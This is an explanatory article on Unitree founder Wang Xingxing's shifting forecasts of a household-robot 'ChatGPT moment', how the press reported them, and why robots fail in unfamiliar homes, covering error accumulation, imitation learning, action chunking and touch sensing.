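His other remarks suggest that much more would have to happen. In August 2025 he told Liu and Qiao that the industry needed cheaper, longer-lasting hardware and very large-scale manufacturing. According to *China's Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Ning, 2026), he also said companies were working on supply chains, affordability and after-sales service. Jiang Zheyuan, founder of the robot maker Noetix, told Ning that a shortage of any one of a humanoid's hundreds or thousands of components can halt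 production.

Errors also do more harm in a home than in a chat window. Early ChatGPT users put up with many wrong answers because they could ignore a bad paragraph and ask again, which they can't do with a scratched table. An 80% success rate that was enough to make a chatbot popular might therefore disappoint people who had paid for a robot. Passing the test would not be enough to bring robots into wide use, though it would remove what Wang considers the biggest obstacle.

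### The case for the test

Despite its gaps, the test is a better target than most that robot companies offer. The Next Web called it "unusually specific for a sector that trades heavily on vagueness". Wang He, founder of the robot company Galbot, uses a similar threshold of 70% to 80%. The Next Web questioned whether the similarity reflected agreement among engineers or just a popular talking point.

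The test is also hard to pass with a rehearsed show. Liu (2026), in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, points out that the Spring Festival Gala stage is a controlled environment. Unitree could rehearse for that stage, but not for a randomly chosen flat where the resident decides what to ask for. If the company picked the homes or the requests, it could rehearse for those too, so someone else should choose them.

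Wang has publicly repeated this test for about a year, so he can't easily replace it with a weaker one. When he shortened his forecast in October 2026, China Daily still gave the double 80% as his benchmark.

Showing that a robot fails also takes much less testing than showing that it passes. If a robot really reached 80% in four homes out of five, the chance of it falling short in all five of five randomly chosen homes would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. Testers would have to make enough requests in each home to tell a real shortfall from bad luck, but 20 should be enough if the robot managed only a handful of them. A journalist with a borrowed robot and five willing households could therefore refute a false claim within a week.

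## When did he say it would happen, and how has his answer changed?

Wang began his August forecast with the words "I hope". In the transcript on Sina, he says it might take two to three years if things go fast and five or even ten if they go slowly. He then describes a robot that would pass his test. 吴 and colleagues also quote the "I hope", but they put the dates and the robot in one sentence. That is probably closer to what he meant, since he was hoping for the robot rather than a wait of up to ten years, and gave the dates in the middle of the thought.

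Some English versions are firmer than the Chinese. Quiroz-Gutierrez uses "at the fastest" and "at the slowest", and the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post uses "at the latest", which makes the figures sound like limits. In Chinese they are closer to two scenarios, one if the work goes well and one if it goes badly, and he said "might" about both. A four-year wait would fall between them, and he didn't rule out a 12-year wait. He gave no probability for either scenario and no most likely year.

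Reuters also gave the dates for a slightly different event, "a major leap in robot software". In the Chinese versions, the dates refer to the ChatGPT moment itself.

### How one range became several headlines

Most outlets that covered the speech reported the whole range but led with different parts of it. 吴 and colleagues and China Science Daily put "two or three years at the fastest" in their headlines and the longest estimate in the text. The Next Web described robots as "nearing" the moment in its headline, but said in its first paragraph that the moment might still be a decade away. Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026), which relied on a Global Times report, gave only the shortest estimate.

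Editors put different headlines on the same Reuters report. Hong Kong's RTHK ran it as *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026), and Singapore's CNA ran it as *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment', says Unitree CEO* (2026). The Jerusalem Post predicted a breakthrough "within two to three years" in its subheading, but used the words "still years away" in a later section heading. Jungco (2026) chose the headline *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* but warned in the text that the software might be years away, while Quiroz-Gutierrez put "still years from" in the headline.

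These headlines don't contradict each other, because two to three years is near for an investor with a ten-year fund and far for someone who wants a household robot this winter. The word "nearing" probably also comes partly from Wang's slide, which described the industry as moving towards the moment. Reuters quoted him as saying "We are marching towards" it. This wording gives no timeframe, and a headline writer can easily shorten it to "near".

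The timing of the speech encouraged journalists to take the gloomier reading. Wang spoke the morning after Unitree's shares had closed 460% above their offer price, and even a three-year wait looked disappointing next to that rise. The Next Web remarked that chief executives don't usually lower expectations the morning after a successful listing.

The reports also differed on his earlier forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that in 2025 Wang had expected the breakthrough within five years. According to The Next Web, he had been "talking about two years". Both accounts are defensible because Wang gave several forecasts in 2025.

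### Fifteen months of forecasts

The table lists Wang's forecasts from August 2025 to November 2026. The last column counts forward from the date of each remark.

| Date | Venue | What he said | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | One to three years, three to five, or within five, depending on the report | 2026 to 2030 |
| November 2025 | Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | A conditional remark about the next year or two | 2026 or 2027, if at all |
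| December 2025 | State television interview | Perhaps in the next year or two | 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2026 | Remarks to the press | Large-scale commercial use in three to five years, a decade at most (a different event) | 2029 to 2031, 2036 at the latest |
| April 2026 | Speech | Hopefully within two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |
| 22 July 2026 | Digital Silk Road forum, Xi'an | Hopefully in two or three years at the fastest | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |
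| 20 August 2026 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | "I hope": two to three years if fast, five or even ten if slow | 2028 or 2029 if fast, 2031 to 2036 if slow |
| 24 September 2026 | Digital trade expo, Hangzhou | In the next few years | No clear date |
| 12 October 2026 | China International Industry Fair, Shanghai | Possibly even within one or two years, if fast | 2027 or 2028 if fast |
| 22 October 2026 | Company and industry events, Hangzhou | One to two years if fast, two to three if slow | 2027 to 2029 |
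| 22 October 2026 | State television interview | Next year if fast, perhaps the year after if slow, about five years at the latest | 2027 or 2028, 2031 at the latest |
| 4 November 2026 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | 2027 will very probably be a tipping point | 2027 |
| November 2026 | APEC business summit | The breakthrough is close to a tipping point | No date |

The reports behind the August 2025 entry disagree. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives three to five years in its opening paragraph, but later gives one to three years for robots that can work by themselves in unfamiliar environments, which is the same event described differently. Liu and Qiao's headline gives one to five years. Wang probably gave both a fast and a slow estimate then too, and reporters chose between them, as they did a year later.

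He was more optimistic by the end of 2025. At Hongqiao he mentioned the next year or two only conditionally, but the headline of 纯钧's report on the December interview says the moment may come within that time. The Next Web may have taken its two-year figure from these remarks.

In February, Wang gave a forecast for large-scale commercial use, which by his own reasoning comes after a robot passes the test. TechNode reported that he put it three to five years away, and no more than a decade. He compared the technology to a ten-year-old child. Reading the February figures as a forecast of the ChatGPT moment would make it seem that he changed his mind twice in four months.

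By April he was saying the moment was two to three years away, and he repeated that estimate in July. Yicai reported the July remark as two or three years "at the fastest". Guangming Online left those words out of its report on the same speech, which made his earliest date look like the date he expected.

Neither end of the August range was new. He had given the early end in April and July, and had mentioned a decade in February, though for a different event. He had already pushed the early end back at some point between December and April, at least four months before the listing, although The Next Web wrote in a subheading that he used the August conference to "talk the timeline down".

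### Why he shortened it in October

On 12 October, a host at the industry fair's opening panel asked Wang how long robots would take. The Paper quotes him as saying that the tipping point could come relatively quickly, possibly even within a year or two. STAR Market Daily published a longer quotation that includes his reasons.

He mentioned GPT-6 first. It is a large, general-purpose AI model, trained mainly on text, images and code and not built for any one robot or task. He said it had greatly changed how people in the industry understood their own field, and that Unitree had put it on various robots for all sorts of tasks, with very good results. *王兴兴预言GPT-7将打穿具身，我们感受到焦虑在蔓延* (天南具身公园, 2026), a commentary written on 13 October, says GPT-6 had been out for a month and a half. That would put its release about ten days after the August speech, so Wang could not have taken it into account then.

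He described some of these tests in Hangzhou ten days later. Unitree had run GPT-6 on its G1 humanoid, which painted, washed its brush, played board games and found its way around unfamiliar rooms. According to Sina Finance, he said the team had only written prompts, with no extra training or complicated programming. Engineers call this zero-shot, meaning the model attempts a task without any training on it. In August he had said robots needed retraining for every new task. A model that could do even a few tasks without retraining was a good reason to reconsider, although he gave no success rates.

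He then turned to GPT-7, which he expected OpenAI to release in 2027, and said it might "punch straight through" the problem of embodied AI. 胡 (2026), in *"GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿"，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*, quotes the remark as a conditional, in which GPT-7 might solve the problem directly if it comes out next year. TechRadar based the headline *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* on the remark. This part of his argument therefore depends on OpenAI's schedule and on a product that nobody outside OpenAI had tested.

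As his last reason, he said that his biggest mistake of the past decade or more was not believing in AI enough, and that his faith in it now grew every year. On 22 October, according to Lanjing News, he said he used to talk about the future of AI at Unitree's annual parties and advise colleagues to watch the shares of leading AI companies. He said anyone who had believed him might have made ten times their money or more, and added that he was afraid of wasting even a single day.

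### Did GPT-6 address the problem he had named?

In August Wang blamed the wait on the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, when the hand closes on the object. He still called this the biggest problem on 24 September, almost a month after GPT-6 came out. The news agency Cailianshe quotes him as saying that whoever solved it would have solved robots completely. He gave no date that day more specific than "the next few years".

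The tests he described in October mostly measure perception and planning, rather than control of physical contact. To play a board game, a robot has to recognise the position, choose a move and put a piece roughly where it belongs. To cross an unfamiliar room, it has to interpret what its cameras show and plan a route. Washing a brush does involve contact, but it requires little precision, since a brush that touches the side of the jar still gets clean. Wang made much the same distinction. Sina Finance reports him as saying that GPT-6 had solved some planning and navigation tasks, but that physical interaction still needed work. He said picking up small objects was fairly easy, but assembling precise parts was still difficult, and existing large models were weak at correcting errors once the hand was in contact with something.

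So he shortened his forecast after progress on a part of the problem that he had not considered the main obstacle. That can still be reasonable. If planning and contact both have to work before a robot can pass, solving planning early removes one possible cause of delay. A robot that plans better can also detect a failed grasp and try again. But if contact was always going to take longer, better planning hardly changes the date.

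His argument therefore depends on GPT-7, or some other model, improving how robots handle contact as much as GPT-6 improved their planning. Wang gave a reason to doubt this at the event where he made the prediction. 胡 reports that Wang called data from real robots crucial for getting through the last few centimetres and raising success rates. Training a new model mainly on text, images and code would not add much of that data.

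天南具身公园 found the industry split over GPT-6. Those who praised its performance on robots didn't mention how long it took to think, while others said it was too slow to be useful. In its commentary, 天南具身公园 takes a middle position. It expects developers to reduce the delay by running models closer to the robot and by distillation, which means training a smaller, faster model on a larger one's outputs. It considers the shortage of contact data the harder problem in the short term. This is close to Wang's diagnosis in August and suggests that his reasons for caution still applied in October.

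He did not withdraw them either. On 12 October he said that robots still needed to generalise better and work more efficiently before factories could use them widely. He thought the industry would very likely solve both problems in the next few years. He also expected shops and other commercial services to adopt robots before factories did and, according to Securities Times, homes to adopt them after factories. He usually sets his test in unfamiliar homes, so a robot could be doing useful work in shops well before one passed it.

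### From "might" to "will"

Headlines in October and November made his claims sound firmer than they were. Securities Times wrote in its headline that the tipping point "will arrive within one or two years", but reported in the article that it might do so if things went fast. In an English headline, China Daily described the moment as "arriving in 1-2 yrs". Readers who saw only these headlines would have thought that Wang had shortened his forecast from two to ten years to one to two years. On 12 October he had changed only his earliest estimate and had not mentioned the ten-year one.

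He gave a fuller forecast on 22 October, when he also spoke to state television. In 央视财经's *王兴兴接受央视采访：物理AI"ChatGPT时刻"最快明年到来* (2026), he said the moment could come in 2027 if things went fast, perhaps in 2028 if they went slowly, and in about five years at the latest. This is the first of his 2026 forecasts of the moment to include a latest date, and five years is half the longest wait he had mentioned in August.

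Other reports from Hangzhou that day have slightly different figures. Lanjing News gives one to two years if fast and two to three if slow, while Sina Finance gives one year if fast and three if slow. Both span one to three years and may be versions of the same remark, but they differ on what he expects to happen. Lanjing News reports that he expects the industry to see "more progress", which is very likely in any two-year period. Sina Finance reports a much more ambitious forecast, that large models will "break through" physical AI.

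On 4 November he told the Wuzhen conference that 2027 would very probably be a tipping point for the robot industry or for robot models. He gave a new reason. Yicai reports that he said companies, including Unitree, were making poor use of their existing robot data, and National Business Daily adds that he expected self-improving AI models to use it better and so speed up development. China News Service included his "very probably" in its article but not in its headline. Later that month, at the APEC business summit, he said only that the breakthrough was close and again called generalisation the hardest problem, according to a report on China.com.

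### Has he been accurate?

It is too early to tell whether Wang's forecasts are right, because none of the periods they cover has ended. No robot has passed the test, but his shortest forecast, from December 2025, runs until the end of 2027. His August 2025 forecast runs until 2028 or 2030, depending on the report.

Wang's forecasts have not been consistent. In August 2025 he said the moment was one to five years away. If his view had stayed the same, the range would have been zero to four years by August 2026. He said two to ten instead, and two months later he was back to roughly one to five.

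The midpoint of Wang's forecasts moved more than three years later and then two years earlier within 15 months, so his central estimate is not very stable. He forecast one to five years in August 2025, which puts the midpoint in late 2027. His August 2026 forecast of two to ten years moved it to early 2031, and his October 2026 forecast of one to five years moved it to early 2029. These midpoints use the geometric mean, the square root of the shortest wait multiplied by the longest, which is sensible for waits like these because it treats taking twice as long and taking half as long as equal errors. It gives √(1 × 5), or about 2.2 years, for the shorter range and √(2 × 10), or about 4.5 years, for the longer one. Wang never gave these dates himself, and the calculation assumes that he meant the ends of each range in roughly the same way each time.

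Wang's repeated estimates are more troubling than his changes to them, because each repetition pushes the predicted date back. In December 2025 he said it would take one or two years, and he said the same in October 2026. In August 2025 he said five years at the latest, and he repeated that 14 months later. Forecasts like this can go on for decades without coming true or clearly failing, though 15 months is far too short to conclude that his will.

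His remark about believing in AI too little does not fit this history well. It would justify a shorter forecast if he had repeatedly expected robots to take longer than they did, but his dated forecasts don't show that pattern. In August 2025 he thought the moment might be as little as a year away, and a year later he thought it was at least two years away. He did underestimate other things. He rejected humanoids altogether for years, and his comment about AI shares suggests that he mainly had large models in mind. He may still have been too optimistic about household robots, even if he underestimated chatbots.

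On the other hand, people should change their forecasts when something important happens. GPT-6 came out between the August speech and the October panel, and Unitree could test it on its own robots. A forecaster who stuck to two to three years regardless of the test results would deserve less trust. But it is hard to judge how much the tests should have changed Wang's mind, because he has not published their success rates.

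### How much of this can anyone test?

Taken literally, the August forecast would be right if the moment came at almost any time between August 2028 and August 2036. The Next Web called this range "wide enough to accommodate almost any outcome". The forecast does exclude 2027, which is earlier than his fast case, but by October he considered 2027 possible.

A wide range is reasonable if the uncertainty is real. In July Wang told the Xi'an forum that breakthroughs don't come all at once and often involve a lot of chance, according to the Beijing news account 长安街知事. His wide range fits that view, but he hasn't said how likely each part of it is.

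With probabilities, others could score him. The usual method is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. One reader of the August speech might conclude that Wang gave a 20% chance of the moment coming by August 2029, and another that he gave 60%. Both would be faithful to his words. If the moment did come by then, he would score 0.64 on the first reading and 0.16 on the second, so he would be either much worse than a coin toss or clearly better.

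His November forecast is easier to score because "very probably" suggests a rough probability. Reading it as 80% would give him a Brier score of 0.04 if he is right about 2027 and 0.64 if he is wrong (lower is better). One result would still be weak evidence of his skill, since a forecaster who gives 80% should be wrong one time in five.

The event he is predicting is harder to pin down. In August he described the double 80 percent test as the industry's tipping point, so it is fair to read "tipping point" the same way in October and November. But at Wuzhen he spoke of a tipping point for the industry "or" for robot models, so at the end of 2027 someone could cite either a sharp rise in sales or an impressive new model as proof that he was right. It is fairest to hold him to the double 80 percent test, which he repeated in Hangzhou less than two weeks before Wuzhen.

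He has also made a smaller prediction with an earlier deadline. On 22 October he said he hoped that by the end of 2026 or during 2027, a user would be able to say "help me tidy the room" and a robot would do it. Unitree had already shown a robot tidying a meeting room that it had trained in, so this would be new only in a room the robot had not trained in. Anyone with access to the robot could test that in an untidy room.

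In the television interview, Wang said demand could reach about a million robots in the first year after physical AI breaks through. If someone declares that the moment has arrived but orders stay in the tens of thousands, either the declaration was premature or Wang was wrong about demand. However, a million orders would not prove that the robots could pass the test, because factories might buy them for fixed tasks.

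The end of 2027 will be the first meaningful test of Wang's record, because the December 2025 forecast, the Wuzhen forecast and the fast case from the television interview all expire within a few weeks of each other around then. If robots are still failing in unfamiliar homes at that point, the December 2025 and Wuzhen forecasts will have been wrong. The August 2026 forecast could still come true, since even its fast case runs until August 2029.

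### What his position might lead him to say

Wang has a financial interest in predicting an early date, because doing so makes Unitree's shares more attractive, helps the company recruit and gives customers a reason to start working with its robots now. Unitree launched a new humanoid, the H2-X, on 21 October, the day before he told state television that the moment could come in 2027.

Profit from selling shares is a weaker motive than it may seem, because the STAR Market, the part of the Shanghai exchange where Unitree is listed, generally bars controlling shareholders from selling for three years after a listing. If that applies to Wang, he cannot sell until August 2029. By then, the fast case of his October forecast will have come true or failed. Unitree could still benefit earlier, for instance by raising money at a higher share price.

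Other pressures encourage caution. The head of a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, and a hope spread over eight years is much safer than a promise with a date. Promising a far better robot next year also gives customers a reason not to buy this year's. After a first day of trading like Unitree's, a chief executive might want to lower expectations before any fall in the share price. The Next Web notes that Unitree has published no target date for the household robot he described, so all these dates come from his own remarks and the company has not committed to any of them.

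Wang became more cautious between December and April, while the company was preparing to list, and kept the fast end of his forecast the same in July and August. This timing doesn't support a simple explanation based on incentives. If he had been trying to promote the listing, he should have become more optimistic as it approached. If the listing itself had made him cautious, the change should have come in August.

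The October change is harder to interpret because its timing fits two explanations. In a TMTPost commentary, 斯马克开源 points out that Wang moved his timetable forward while analysts were cutting their valuations of the company, whose shares had fallen more than 60% from their first-day peak. Good news would have been convenient then. But GPT-6 had also just come out, and an honest engineer impressed by it would have said the same things that month.

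The claim about GPT-7 also suits Unitree in a less obvious way. 天南具身公园 argues that if a general-purpose model from outside the industry can run a robot, companies that build only robot "brains" lose much of their value, and companies that make good, cheap bodies gain. It compares the winners to carmakers that buy their software from other companies. Unitree is one of the most likely winners, though it also develops its own models and, Wang says, works with large-model companies in China and abroad. He may well be right about GPT-7, but the founder of a company that made only robot software would have had much less reason to say so publicly.

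Wang's admissions about his robots' limits are better evidence than his predicted dates. He sells robots, so he gains little by telling an audience that his are slower than people, that they fail in the last few millimetres or that factories can't yet use them widely. He was still saying most of this in October, and he is probably right. Until somebody publishes success rates from homes that are new to the robots, listeners have only his word that they will work well enough in a year or two.

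## Why do robots fail in unfamiliar places?

In his August speech, Wang said that many AI models can succeed almost 100% of the time in a fixed scene if developers train them on enough data from it. If the object or the surroundings change slightly, the success rate drops sharply. In the transcript on Sina, he says a robot usually gets the general direction right when it moves, assembles or carries something, but its movements stop matching the real world in the last few centimetres or even millimetres. With its hand almost closed on the object, the robot can't correct the small remaining error and fails.

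Wang called this poor "alignment" between an AI model's inputs and outputs and the real robot. Good alignment in his sense means that the sensor readings match where things really are and the hand goes to the position the model specifies. In AI safety, the word usually means getting a system to act on human values and intentions. Securities Times reported that on 22 October Wang again called physical alignment the central challenge, though he saw early signs that physical AI was about to break through.

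Wang gave no figures for the drop in success rate, and imprecise hardware can't fully explain it. A robot that succeeds almost every time in a fixed scene is already precise enough over the last few millimetres there, and it has the same motors and fingers in the next room. Training in one place probably hides some of the errors. If the camera used to record demonstrations always places a shelf 7 mm too far to the left, the model learns movements that correct for this. In another room the camera may place the shelf too far to the right, and the learned correction then adds to the error.

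Wang's diagnosis fits a robot that reaches a cup and then fumbles it. Robots can also fail long before the last few centimetres of a reach, for example at a cupboard door that opens with a push.

### Where the error enters a grasp

If a robot is picking up a cup 80 cm from its camera, and the camera is tilted half a degree from the angle recorded in the software, the calculated position of the cup will be off by about 7 mm. Shiny metal, clear glass and black objects can cause further errors in depth readings. China Securities Journal's *从炫技到干活 从分歧到共识* (2026) describes a data-collection device at the August conference that came with extra software to correct these errors.

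The model then plans a movement based on the cups in its training data. If those cups were wider than this one, the model may send the fingers to the wrong height or stop closing them too soon. The plan also relies on a picture taken before the arm moved, so it will be out of date if someone nudges the cup.

The motors add their own error. Gears have a little play, and an arm bends slightly under load. An error of half a degree at the shoulder moves a hand 60 cm away by about 5 mm. If the camera's error is in the same direction, the hand will be 12 mm off.

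A robot's success rate stays near 100% as long as its errors fit within the task's tolerance, then drops quickly as the errors grow. Suppose a grasp works whenever the hand is within 10 mm of the right position, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The robot then succeeds in 98.8% of attempts. If the standard deviation doubles to 8 mm, the rate falls to 78.9%. If it stays at 4 mm but a new room shifts every attempt 10 mm to one side, only half succeed.

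Contact with an object creates different problems. As the fingers close, the hand often blocks the camera's view, and a finger that lands early can push the cup away. Position errors also cause force errors, because a stiff finger commanded to close 2 mm too far on a hard mug presses on it heavily.

The cup can still slip once the robot has hold of it. To lift it between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

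F = mg / (2μ)

where m is the cup's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between finger and cup. For a 300-gram cup, this is about 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 7.4 newtons if the cup is wet and μ is 0.2. The two cups may look almost the same to a camera. Without a sense of touch, the robot could squeeze every cup hard enough for the wet one, but then it would crush paper cups.

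### When errors accumulate

China Science Daily paraphrased Wang as saying that a robot accumulates error each time it goes through the cycle of sensing and moving. In the transcript he says only that every input and output brings some deviation and loss. Whether the deviations add up depends on how well the robot corrects them:

next error = a × current error + b

Here b is the new error in each cycle and a is the share of the old error that remains after correction. Suppose b is 2 mm. A robot that corrects nothing (a = 1) could be 40 mm off after 20 cycles. If it removes half the existing error each cycle (a = 0.5), the total error never exceeds 4 mm. But if its corrections are slightly wrong and make the existing error 10% larger each cycle (a = 1.1), it will be about 110 mm off after 20 cycles.

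Feedback can't remove an error that the sensors don't detect. If the camera locates the cup 7 mm too far left, the robot may steer accurately to the wrong place. It does better if the same camera sees both the hand and the cup, because the camera may misjudge both positions by the same amount.

Errors also accumulate across the steps of a task. If a task has n steps, all of them must succeed and their failures are independent, a robot that completes the whole task 80% of the time needs a success rate per step of

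p = 0.8^(1/n)

The table also shows the rate the robot needs if it can notice a failed step and retry it once, assuming the first attempt didn't make things worse.

| Steps in the task | Success rate per step, no retries | Success rate per attempt, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.6% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 85.1% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 93.3% |

This helps explain why a small change in the scene can cause so many failures. A robot that succeeds at 99.5% of steps completes a ten-step task 95% of the time. In a new room where it succeeds at 95% of steps, it completes the task only 60% of the time. These figures assume that steps fail independently, which is not fully true in practice, since one badly placed camera can spoil several steps. When failures cluster like this, the robot can reach 80% overall with a lower success rate per step than it would need if failures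 were independent.

### Why copying people can go wrong

Training a robot to copy recorded human actions is called behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

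J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total cost of the task, where each step costs between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the model departs from the expert's action in situations the expert reached.

The cost grows with the square because a longer task has more steps at which the robot can make its first mistake and more steps left to spoil afterwards. Suppose a robot that goes off course never recovers, so that every later step costs 1. The expected extra cost is then at most

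ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

With an error rate of 0.1%, this is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it.

Robots struggle to recover from mistakes because skilled people rarely make them while demonstrating a task, so the recordings contain many good approaches to a cup but few corrections of bad ones. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise attributes the squared term to an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

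The squared growth is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that if correcting any single mistake adds at most u to the extra cost, the total is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Here ε is instead the error rate in situations that the robot itself reaches, including those it gets into by mistake, so a developer has to train the model on those situations too.

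In DAgger, a method developed by Ross and colleagues, a model first learns from demonstrations and then tries the task. An expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the developer adds these to the data and retrains the model. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. A person can do something similar with a robot by correcting it as it practises.

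None of this guarantees success in an unfamiliar kitchen. The error rate in the first formula comes from situations like those in the recordings, which don't include this kitchen. In a new room, a robot may start in a situation its training didn't cover, whereas in a familiar room it would reach one only after making a mistake.

### Is a language model any different?

Wang said in his speech that language models don't have this problem because they work with digital codes, so their inputs and outputs are "lossless", whereas a robot loses something each time. When a language model outputs the token (a word or part of a word) for "cup", the computer stores exactly that token and can feed it back unchanged. A robot told to bend its elbow by 30 degrees might bend it by 29.6, and the joint sensor might report 29.8.

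Variation in hardware explains part of the difference between robots and chatbots. A chatbot runs in much the same way on any suitable computer, but two robots of the same model have slightly different cameras and gears, which also change with wear.

But errors can build up even when a computer stores every token perfectly, because it preserves the wrong ones too. If a language model makes an arithmetic mistake in the second line of a calculation, it can carry the wrong number through to the last line. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. A model that is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous symbol makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it has to rely on its own output.

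In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a better argument for Wang's contrast. A model can match an expert's choice of token exactly, but a joint angle can take any value in a range, so a copy will nearly always be slightly off. They prove that in some control problems this error grows exponentially with the length of the task. With discrete choices, such as tokens, it grows no faster than a power of the length, such as its square.

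Errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where a small push dies away by itself. In the proof, the learner's data fit two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both stable, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any simple policy that copies the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of them, and small errors grow there. In a simulation of such a system, every trained model eventually did worse than random movements or no movement at all.

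These are deliberately difficult problems, and picking up a cup may be much easier. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the squared growth is avoidable too. Under certain conditions, a model trained with log loss, a standard loss function, needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. A simulated two-legged walker, whose joints move continuously, performed equally well relative to the expert at every length tested. Length also made little difference in small language-generation experiments, although those results were less clear-cut.

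Wang is therefore right that continuous movement can be harder to copy than text, but lossless tokens are only part of the reason.

### Acting on old pictures

Many robots already limit these errors by action chunking, which means carrying out several actions predicted from one picture before looking again. This usually helps, even though the robot ignores new pictures in the meantime. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, models that executed four or eight actions at a time strayed less than one that chose each action separately.

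In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied why chunking helps, using simulations and real robots. One common explanation is that chunking leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. They tested this on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each, using a model that made a new decision at every step but based it on an older picture. This model did as well as chunking or better, so fewer decisions can't be the main reason.

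They found that people's actions in the demonstrations were easiest to predict from camera pictures taken about ten steps earlier, which suggests that people react with a delay. Using older pictures also reduced the build-up of errors. In other tests, the delay didn't explain everything. A model trained on chunks learns to predict each action from pictures taken at many different times beforehand. Lazzati and colleagues found that such a model behaves like a group of models whose errors partly cancel out.

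Chunking helps a robot move steadily towards a cup. But if the cup moves just before contact, the robot may still be acting on an older picture. Lazzati and colleagues measured success on whole tasks, so their results don't show how much chunking helps or hurts in the last few millimetres.

### More varied data

The most obvious remedy for failure in new places is to train robots in more places. Simchowitz and colleagues offer some theoretical support, proving that simple behaviour cloning works well, with limited build-up of error, if the expert's demonstrations keep the system stable and cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines chunking with the deliberate collection of demonstrations that explore more situations. Starting demonstrations with the hand in awkward positions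 adds more variety than repeating the same smooth grasp a thousand times, and it shows the model how to recover.

The theorem covers variety within one task and one physical system. It doesn't show how many kitchens a robot needs to train in before it can work in a new one, so the case for simply training in more places rests more on the industry's experience. Li Yao, a vice-president of Noitom Robotics, told China Securities Journal that the industry has about a hundredth of the data it needs. Li gave no calculation, and Noitom supplies such data.

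Companies are trying to fill the data gap with recordings of people. At the conference, the data company Lightwheel announced 100,000 hours of human data for anyone to use. Much of the industry now collects first-person video because it is cheap. However, Ye Yangsheng, co-founder of Seer Robotics, said the best data still come from real robots, including those that people steer remotely.

Cheap recordings are more useful for teaching a robot the broad steps of a task than the final contact with an object. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of a Shenzhen AI company, told the newspaper that motion-capture equipment is hard to make both precise and portable. From a recording that is a centimetre out, a robot can learn which cupboard to open, but not where to put a fingertip to within a millimetre. Collecting more recordings with the same error won't make the robot's touch more precise.

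### Rodney Brooks and the missing touch data

Rodney Brooks, whose group at MIT started building humanoids in 1992, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because videos leave out touch and force.

Supporters of the video approach point out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved greatly once they learned from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case engineers had first worked out how to present the data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to preserve what listeners need. Image systems use a network structure inspired by animal vision, and language models divide text into tokens. People have long recorded and sent sound, pictures and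 text, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back.

As evidence that touch matters, Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks also cites research that counted about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the smooth skin of a hand, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which a robot needs to sense to hold a wet cup.

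The videos show only one person, and she eventually lit the match using her eyesight and the feeling in the rest of her hand. They are good evidence that touch makes handling faster and more reliable, but weaker evidence that a robot can't handle objects without it. Some chores need little touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots work with a precision of 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to fold towels.

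A lack of touch alone also doesn't explain why robots succeed less often when the scene changes. A robot without touch sensors lacks them in its training room too, where, by Wang's account, it can succeed almost every time. Training can probably make up for the missing sense as long as the cup is always the same weight and equally slippery, because the model can learn one grip that works. The robot would need touch most with an unfamiliar cup, when it has to find out how hard to squeeze.

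Some researchers and companies are already adding touch sensing. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT with a robot hand attached about 10 cm away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect. The wearer feels some force through the joints, but not the touch itself.

The marketing director of a Beijing company that makes force sensors told China Securities Journal that humanoids now usually carry four of them, two in the wrists and two in the ankles, though the company has an interest in saying so. A wrist sensor measures the overall force and twist on the hand, so it could detect that a finger has hit the table, but it gives much less information about a cup slipping between two fingertips.

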